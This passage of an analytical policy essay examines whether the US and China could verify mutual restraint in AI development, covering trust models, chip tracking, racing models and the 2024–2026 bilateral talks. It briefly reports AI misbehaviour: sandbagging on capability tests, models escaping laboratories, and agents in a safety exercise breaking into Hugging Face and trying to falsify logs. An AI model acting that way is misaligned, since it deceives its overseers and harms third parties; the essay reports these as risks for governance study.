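The state would lose 2 by trusting a cheat (0 instead of 2) and 1 by racing against an honest partner (3 instead of 4). Because the first loss is twice the second, the state would need to think its partner at least twice as likely to act in good faith as to cheat before holding back. Katzke and Futerman's threshold of 11% comes from the same calculation, but their payoffs make racing against an honest partner by far the worse mistake.

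Now suppose that inspectors would catch a cheat early enough for the other side to restart its own laboratories. Being exploited would do less harm, so its value might be 1.5 instead of 0. Holding back then pays when

4p + 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/3.

Restraint now makes sense even for a state that thinks the other will probably cheat, although neither government has become more honest. If early detection also lowered the value of cheating from 3 to 2.5, the minimum chance of the other state holding back that would justify restraint would fall to a quarter.

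The two states would need to trust each other. A trustworthy China that saw only a 50% chance of American good faith would race under the original payoffs. An American government that knew this would have to race too, even if it was certain that China was trustworthy. Washington therefore needs to judge how much Beijing trusts it, as well as whether Beijing is trustworthy.

### Signals that a cheat would not send

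A government can try to raise the other side's estimate of its trustworthiness by doing something an untrustworthy government would avoid. Political scientists call this a costly signal, but a sacrifice alone does not make it convincing. Suppose an untrustworthy state values exploiting the other side at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and a mutual race at 2. If the other side believes its signal and holds back, it gains 2, because it can cheat and get 4 instead of 2. A trustworthy state also gains 2, because it gets mutual restraint instead of a mutual race. If the signal took 1 from either state, both would find it worth sending, so it would not show which kind of state had sent it. If it took 1 from a trustworthy state and 3 from an untrustworthy one, only the trustworthy state would gain by sending it, and the other side could tell them apart.

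Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. One of his cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A Soviet Union that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, while one that wanted only to be safe could manage without them.

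An honest state must also be able to send the signal without taking too great a risk. Kydd's followers disagree with the offensive realists, who expect states to assume the worst, about whether such signals usually exist. Yoder and Haynes (2020) point out that there is little evidence from real rivalries, so they tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. The participants played for small sums, which makes their behavior an imperfect guide to how governments that fear for their survival would act.

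Beijing's best signals would be steps that are much more expensive for a government with a secret project:

- It could declare all its advanced chips, including those that reached China in breach of American export controls. An honest government would suffer some embarrassment, while a cheat would lose the chips it had meant to hide.
- It could open one of its largest data centres to foreign inspectors before the United States opened one of its own.
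- It could stop a large training run and let outsiders confirm that the chips were idle.

Washington could take the last two steps as well, and others that China could not:

- Congress could write limits on American developers into law, so that the next president could not cancel them with a signature.
- The government could allow China to buy more advanced chips for use in data centres that inspectors monitor. An America bent on dominance would hardly give up its advantage in chips, though Chinese officials might suspect that it only wanted to help Nvidia's sales.

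An American promise not to seek dominance would be welcome in Beijing, but a United States that did seek dominance could make the same promise just as easily. A pause would also fail as a signal if outsiders could not observe it, however much the pausing state gave up. Khrushchev's halt to nuclear testing in 1958 was easy to confirm because tests were hard to hide. A halt to AI training would not be visible in the same way, so even the opening gesture depends on some form of verification.

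### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification begin with advanced AI chips, which only a few factories can make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a simple accounting system. Each state would tell an international body where its chips were, give every chip a unique identifier and declare the machines that make them. It would keep the chips in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping sites, except during short trips between them. Inspectors would mainly look for large numbers of chips outside these sites.

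New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory these processors need. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Tracking new chips will become harder if Huawei builds a full supply chain inside China, because inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories.

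Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the remaining problem in two. Inspectors have to establish that what a state declares about its computing is true, and that it has declared everything. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

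- security features inside the chips, which can record what the chips do
- devices on the cables between chips, which intercept the data they exchange
- sensors, such as power meters, which show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

Power meters can help catch a state that declares a harmless job and runs a forbidden one beside it. If a data centre uses twice the electricity its declared work should need, it is also running something else.

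Inspectors may also want to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An agreement could therefore ban large training runs while letting hospitals and offices keep using their existing models. But the draft also says that nobody yet knows how hard inference would be to monitor. This is a serious gap if AI systems that do AI research could start an intelligence explosion, because they do that research by inference.

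Even perfect monitoring would only show that a state was obeying the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that a limit on computing power may fail to prevent the danger it is aimed at, for example because developers find ways to build a more capable model with the same number of chips.

### Checking a training run without reading it

An inspector who could read a rival's code and data would soon know whether it was keeping the agreement, but could also steal them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group in Oxford, describes the ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while each side's most important secrets stay safe. Its main report on the subject, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, explains how states might come close to it. Applied to a Chinese training run, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

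1. While the model trains, hardware in the data centre turns the code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A string gives away nothing about the file behind it, but if anyone altered the file, the string would no longer match.
2. American inspectors receive the strings.
3. China sends the files themselves to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together and from which neither can extract data.
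4. Computers there confirm that the files match the strings and test whether the run broke any rule.
5. Both governments receive the verdict and nothing else.

The method depends on the hardware that produces the strings. Some leading chips already have suitable features, called confidential computing. But adding new ones would take years, and China would have to believe that an American chip held no hidden functions. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and the techniques that might allow this would destroy the chip. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to a data centre's network. These could use older manufacturing methods that both countries understand, and a concentrated effort might produce them within months.

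Later research aims to further reduce what the two sides have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to examine every chip or server.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made their task difficult by assuming that developers could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms would keep lowering the number of chips needed, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. On those assumptions, they concluded that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verification of rules on AI in weapons, even after that effort.

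### Hidden data centres and untested devices

No country has used a system like this to police a rival. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, write that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them. They expect that a state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls verification of many agreements feasible even at short notice, but says that most of the methods it surveys need years of development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same work lists certifying tests of what a model can do as a further task.

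The layers that rely on people are available now, but their value here is doubtful. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would be accusing a one-party state, and an American who reported a secret military project would risk prison.

Undeclared sites are probably the weakest point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a hundred sites just below that limit could hold nearly a million.

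Public records give only a partial picture of where AI chips are and who owns them. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, identified the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners held another 1.12 million, and smaller or unknown owners held 3.36 million. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. But a state that entered an agreement with hidden chips could keep the advantage they gave it, and tracking new production would not reveal them.

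A state could also cheat through its military computing. The draft treaty on superintelligence would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to admit inspectors. Lighter checks would make the treaty easier to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat could put a forbidden project at one of these sites. Harack and colleagues propose research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to a secret location.

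| What inspectors check | How | What a rival learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Identifiers, factory records, visits | The country's total computing power | Chips hidden before the agreement |
| Large data centres | Satellites, permits, power supply | Locations that an enemy could attack | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Power use | Meters inside declared sites | How hard the chips are working | Needs accurate estimates of what each job should use |
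| Training runs | Commitments, network devices, a neutral data centre | Only the verdict, if the system is secure | Unbuilt or untested equipment |

States could already verify restraint crudely by disconnecting their AI chips and letting inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this would also end the economic benefits of running AI, and so make restraint much more expensive. A Chinese government that wants AI in every factory would have to want an agreement very badly to accept that. Better verification devices would reduce the economic loss. If Washington and Beijing wait to develop them until they have agreed on limits, they will have to choose between an expensive agreement and one they cannot check.

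### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

In the trust calculation, restraint is a single choice, but developers can speed up or slow down at any time and watch what others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two developers in this position. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. Once the more capable developer passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk never falls, and usually rises, as that developer moves further past the threshold.

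In this model, racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means that two equally capable developers keep to the safety threshold as it rises. Whether racing or pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure that danger with a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant risk that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. A developer's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

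| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The boundaries between the regions depend on how much profit a developer loses by pacing, which means giving up 1 − g of capability growth. For each unit of growth forgone, a developer's own pacing lowers its profit by α, and its rival's pacing raises it by β. Each therefore loses α − β per unit if both pace, and a developer that paces alone loses α. In the bottom region, the danger is great enough that pacing is worthwhile even if the rival always races. In the middle region, pacing is worthwhile only if the rival paces too, as in a trust game. In the top region, both make more money if both race, although neither counts the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

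Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. If safety advances at half of full speed, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5, and racing stops being stable above 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because developers give up less by waiting for it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience favours pacing, since the worst risks of a race come late.

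### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

So far, the assumption has been that each developer immediately sees what the other is doing. A developer that starts to race then gains little, because its rival immediately does the same. The two can therefore hold back whenever both prefer that to a race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its developer releases it. A side that cheats can race throughout that time while the other paces. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but no faster than full speed, so the cheat keeps its head start. Longer secrecy makes the head start larger and cheating more tempting. At intermediate levels of danger, the two sides keep pacing only if the period of secrecy is below a certain length.

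How long a delay pacing can survive depends strongly on the danger. This example assumes α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3, safety advancing at half speed and a constant hazard once the developers pass the threshold. By the paper's formulas, pacing can then survive no delay if the hazard is 0.5, a delay of about 0.2 units of time if it is 0.7, about 0.6 units if it is 0.9, and any delay if it is 1. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters, but the comparison shows that fear can partly make up for poor verification.

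Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their unreleased AI models. This version of their theoretical model assumes that a secret system creates no risk until its developer releases it. That assumption is doubtful for loss of control, because a real system could escape from the laboratory. The risk of escape would give a cautious cheat another reason to hesitate, but it would also expose the cheat's rival to a danger the rival could not see.

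The paper models profit-maximising companies and mentions a possible application to the United States and China only in a footnote. If governments care mostly about their position relative to each other, β is nearly as large as α, because a gain for one is nearly an equal loss for the other. With β at 1.9 instead of 1, and safety again advancing at half speed, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the upper one stays at 1. Two such rivals gain almost nothing by racing together, so pacing is possible at nearly any level of danger, but racing remains stable over as wide a range as before. On that reading, two hostile governments have more room for restraint than one might expect, but they depend on trust and quick detection.

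### When knowledge of a rival's progress is dangerous

An older, well-known model supports the opposite conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that developers may create more danger when they know more about each other's capabilities. In their model, each team decides once how much effort to spend on safety, and every precaution slows it down. In Roussel and colleagues' summary, teams that know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. If a team knows its rival is a week behind, it can see that skipping one more test may decide the race. It has less reason to think any particular test matters so much if it does not know where it stands.

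*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines a related problem. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a study of how developers invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they are unsure of each other's. When developers are unequal, the effect of learning about a rival's capabilities depends on what they learn. An American laboratory can be more cautious if it learns it is two years ahead, but may feel it has no time for caution if the lead is two weeks.

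The 2016 and 2026 models reach different conclusions largely because developers can do different things with what they know. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, each team makes one decision, so it can use what it learns only to calculate how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers keep watching each other and can respond to acceleration by accelerating too, so knowledge deters cheating. Information is therefore most dangerous when the two governments have no agreement and are nearly level, and most helpful when each has promised to hold back as long as the other does.

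To enforce a limit, Washington needs to know whether a Chinese training run exceeded it, but not how good the resulting model is at designing weapons. A neutral data centre could keep the model's abilities secret by reporting only whether the run complied. Verification would always reveal something about capability, because a list of chips shows a good deal about who is ahead. Privacy-preserving methods are still preferable, and not only because they protect trade secrets. A scheme that published each side's exact position might make a close race more reckless if the agreement broke down.

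### The side that is behind

Even a perfectly verified halt would affect the two countries differently. If the United States is ahead, a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead, and a Chinese government that fears American dominance would be promising to stay in the position it fears. If the agreement instead allowed China to catch up first, the United States would have to stand still while its lead disappeared.

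In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the developer that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader either waits for it or races a little further first. The leader accepts this when a disaster is likely enough and the safety threshold is not too far behind. If the threshold is far behind, the leader prefers to race forever.

The leading state also has to believe that its rival will stop once it has caught up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows down, but the rival draws level and keeps racing, which leaves the leader with a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A freeze would therefore require China to trust the United States with a permanent lead. If the United States instead let China catch up, it would have to trust China to stop at a point when China no longer needed it to wait.

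The two countries could agree on a common ceiling for AI capability, develop freely below it, and stop there until safety research justified raising it. Suppose the United States is at 100, China is at 80, each advances 10 points a year and the ceiling is 110. The United States reaches the ceiling after one year and China after three, so the United States waits for two years. It loses its lead, but China catches up only to a level that both consider manageable. If the ceiling is low enough that nobody below it could threaten a nuclear deterrent, China also has less to fear from the gap while it catches up.

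Two states that agree to cap AI capability need a way to measure it. Harack and colleagues warn of sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Negotiators might limit the size of training runs instead, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved.

Shared safety work is easier to arrange. States can exchange knowledge about AI's dangers or pay for joint research today, and Harack and colleagues consider pooled projects especially easy to verify. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries important for war under a common institution after 1945. Joint research would not change who was ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would make the safety threshold rise faster, which reduces what both sides lose by waiting. But a state can misuse what it receives, so each would probably withhold methods that also help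 build stronger systems.

The United States could also provide chips in return for monitoring. Baker and colleagues argue that if verification could show how buyers use exported chips, it might replace some of the current bans while serving the same security purpose. China would gain computing power, which would give it a reason to welcome inspectors even if it did not fear AI. American opponents would object that China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, so the United States would need to deliver the chips in small batches or use hardware that stops working unless its licence is renewed.

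Guarantees about use would let the leading state stay ahead if it promised not to use its AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on the other side's nuclear command. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and might exclude others from their markets. These standards might help, but identifying a system as military would not show what it was for.

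| Arrangement | What the side behind gains | What the leader gives up | Hardest thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | A lower risk of catastrophe | Further progress, but not its lead | Hidden training |
| Common ceiling | Equality at the ceiling | Its lead, gradually | Capability |
| Shared safety work | Safer systems, but no change in rank | Some knowledge | Misuse of that knowledge |
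| Monitored chips | More computing power | Part of its hold on supply | What the chips do after a breach |
| Guarantees about use | Protection from some threats | Some freedom of action | Military use |

A ceiling combined with shared safety work looks the most promising. It offers China an end to its inferiority and the United States something in return for giving up its lead. Either country would still dislike it if it sought dominance. Guarantees about how AI is used are the weakest of these options because they leave the trailing country most exposed if the leading country changes its mind.

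### Restraint enforced by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats instead of trust. It argues that if one state tried to seize control of the world through AI, its rivals could stop it by damaging its project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. It calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Fudenberg and Koh describe the proposal, the threat of such attacks might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

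The threat has an advantage over costly signals because it could restrain a dominance seeker or an indifferent racer, neither of which would stop out of fear of AI. It would also give a state that wanted to hold back some protection if the other cheated. In the first example of this section, being exploited was worth 0. Suppose sabotage would work half the time and, when it did, leave the betrayed state with 3. Being exploited would then be worth 1.5 on average, so the necessary level of trust would again fall from two thirds to one third.

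The possibility of war can cancel most of that gain. Suppose sabotage has a 10% chance of starting a war worth −10, and is otherwise equally likely to succeed or fail. Being exploited is then worth only 0.35, and the threshold rises to about 62%, close to its original level. The threat of sabotage is also less believable, because carrying it out would mean risking war with a nuclear power. Resuming the race, the punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model, is slower but easier to believe.

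A threat of sabotage depends on the same knowledge as an agreement. A state has to notice the forbidden project in time, recognise that it has become dangerous and know where it is. A missile on a launch pad is easy to recognise, but large training runs may look much alike from outside. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one spread over many small sites. Destroying a data centre may also only delay the project if a copy of the model exists elsewhere.

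Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a state can discourage attacks on its AI projects. It can protect or hide them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less reason to attack. Protecting and hiding projects would weaken the threat of sabotage and make verification harder, so a state preparing to survive an attack would look like one preparing to cheat. Retaliation is difficult when the attack is covert. If a Chinese data centre caught fire, Beijing might not know whether the cause was American sabotage, a criminal or faulty wiring, and could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

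American threats of sabotage might also lead a frightened China to build better-protected laboratories and speed up its programme. An agreement could make the threat less provocative by stating in advance which projects would justify a response and letting inspectors check before anyone acted.

Some proposals would also give the parties a switch to disable chips used to break the rules. Using it would be far safer than a missile strike. But Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a switch that the other could use alone.

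## What the US-China talks of 2024 to 2026 show

By late November 2026, neither government had publicly asked the other to accept inspectors or a cap on AI training, so nobody had seen how China would answer such a request. But the two countries first held official talks on AI in 2024, and each theory of Chinese motives predicts how China would behave in such talks.

An indifferent racer would attend talks that brought prestige or better trade terms but avoid any commitment that slowed its labs. A conditional racer would accept limits that bound both countries and that it could verify, but would refuse any that kept it permanently behind. A dominance seeker would use the talks to slow the United States, for instance by welcoming American restraint while delaying inspections at home.

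These predictions differ for limits on speed, such as a cap on training runs or a required delay before release, but are nearly the same for measures against accidents, such as a hotline. Even a government that thinks loss of control is science fiction does not want a faulty program to start a war, and a hotline does not slow its AI development.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An observer starts out thinking China is equally likely to be any of the three kinds of government. The middle columns give the chance that each kind would respond as described, and the last column gives the observer's new probability that China is a conditional racer.

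| China's response | Indifferent racer | Conditional racer | Dominance seeker | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a hotline | 80% | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| Accepts a limit on speed that inspectors check | 5% | 70% | 20% | 74% |
| Refuses that limit | 95% | 30% | 80% | 15% |

The hotline changes the estimate by only 3 points from its starting value of 33%. An offer to limit speed would change it much more, whether China accepted or refused.

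### The Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

The first formal talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If so, its attendance is weak evidence of how much it feared AI.

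In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, and the official Chinese summary included the same point. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* describes the affirmation as the first step of its kind between the two countries on either nuclear arms or AI.

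All three theories predict that China would agree to this. Leaders have every reason to keep that decision for themselves, whatever they think of AI. The statement covered only the final decision. If a president personally gave the order because a faulty AI system had reported an incoming attack, both governments would still have kept their word. The statement provided no way to check compliance and did not affect how fast anyone developed AI.

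China was much less forthcoming about nuclear weapons themselves. Washington had spent months pressing for arms talks, which had briefly resumed and then stalled. The Pentagon had estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States. A conditional racer might refuse to negotiate from that position because a limit could lock in its inferiority, but a government that simply wanted a larger arsenal would refuse too.

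The AI talks then lapsed. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

### The agreement to talk in May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue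 on AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting the two countries to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance.

Bessent's version would have demanded more of China. A serious protocol on non-state actors would have required Beijing to restrict some of the open models that Chinese companies publish, because terrorists and criminals can download them too. Restricting those models, which Guo did not mention, would not have slowed the building of new ones, but it would have reduced Chinese companies' influence abroad.

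In June, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called for the US and China to govern AI together and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" dividing the world into rival spheres, according to the South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI iron curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

By July the governments had announced few details of the dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quoted Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who valued talks because they gave Americans "visibility into where China is going". She also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read this would have had good reason to send delegates who revealed as little as possible.

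Chinese commentators were suspicious too. Asia Times (2026) reported their view that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its technology controls anyway. Washington did tighten them in November, but that does not confirm the commentators' explanation for its request.

### The appeals to slow down and China's answer

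On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an appeal for slower development. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Only the third step required China's participation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

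Two days later Guo called the American discussion "fear-mongering". The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* describes this as rejecting the executives' calls to pace development. The remark best fits an indifferent racer. It fits a dominance seeker less well, because a government that wanted the United States to fall behind should have welcomed American companies' proposals to slow down. It might still have objected if it expected pressure to slow down too.

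A conditional racer could have objected to a general slowdown on practical grounds, because slowing down while American models led would have preserved the American lead. But Guo attacked the warnings themselves rather than the terms. A government eager for mutual limits could have said it would consider them if Washington made a formal offer. Guo's answer is therefore some evidence against the view that China was looking for a deal, but the next day he called for stronger safeguards against loss of control, which makes his answer harder to read as indifference.

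Guo was also answering private executives, who could not commit the United States to anything. Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. If China had accepted the appeals, it would have agreed to a policy the American government opposed.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) on the day of Guo's remark. The piece, whose full headline adds "Don't count them out either," noted that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

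### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent also wanted more openness between what he called the number one and number two AI powers. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

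Because the talks left out chip controls, they are a poor test of a conditional racer. Chinese officials complain about these controls more than about any other American AI policy. The talks could make an accident less likely, but they offered China no relief from the American pressure that might be making it race.

Trade gave Beijing another reason to be agreeable. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. A tariff truce was due to expire in November, and the two governments later extended it by two months. Even a Chinese government with no interest in AI safety might have agreed to a hotline to keep those negotiations friendly.

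*Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Xi said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate, and should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". It also reports that Trump stressed the importance of dialogue on a technology that bears on humanity's future. Trump sounded less concerned in his own post that day, saying he wanted to leave AI as it was.

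Xi also described healthy economic competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other and nobody has to lose, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. A government that was behind and wanted only to draw level might say this, but so might one that hoped to persuade the leading country to relax.

The White House published the American terms on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces. The two countries would hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported substantially the same terms the next day but called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

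The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and the term does not appear in the Chinese one. The disagreement is harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious about any understanding that only one government has described.

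On 28 September Guo called talks with the United States an "important pathway" and also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). On the American side, Bessent had suggested that later talks could cover both autonomous agents that nobody could control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

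### What an incident channel could do

Berkowitz noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country.

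During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a similar group from an American laboratory entered a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. An early American warning could prevent retaliation.

But Beijing would have to believe the warning, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim may be unable to tell which it has suffered. Washington could send records of what the agents did, though these might contain commercial or military secrets. Triolo said how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The records might also be wrong, because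 the agents that entered Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs.

The first real notification would be better evidence of Chinese motives than the agreement was. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing promptly told Washington, it would be exposing a weakness in its own programme to reduce a shared danger. A leadership indifferent to that danger would be tempted to hide the accident. Still, the notification would be evidence that China was willing to cooperate on accidents, and only indirect evidence that it would slow down.

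### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the incident channel, he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

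The exchange of testing methods was the most promising item for anyone worried about loss of control. Better tests might reveal a dangerous model before it left the laboratory, and sharing them would not necessarily help the other side build faster. But tests slow development only if developers must hold back models that fail, and Bessent did not describe any such requirement.

### The Shenzhen meeting and human control of military decisions

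Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If both governments meant this, it would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to a much wider range of uses of military force.

Bessent's first phrase would require a person to be involved every time a drone chose a target, while his second might apply only to something like the start of an invasion. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

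According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. In the Chinese state news agency's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi repeated his general call for human control of AI. That is consistent with what Bessent described, but Xi had made the same call before without any agreement about military AI.

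| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | AI remains under human control |

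A real rule on military decisions would require each side to give something up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their enemies. A commander who has to wait for human approval loses some of that advantage. Liao welcomed the understanding because officers under pressure might otherwise come to rely on whatever a machine recommended. The United States has similar ambitions, and in September its Secretary of War announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Each military would have a reason to interpret the rule loosely, and neither could easily see what the other's software was doing.

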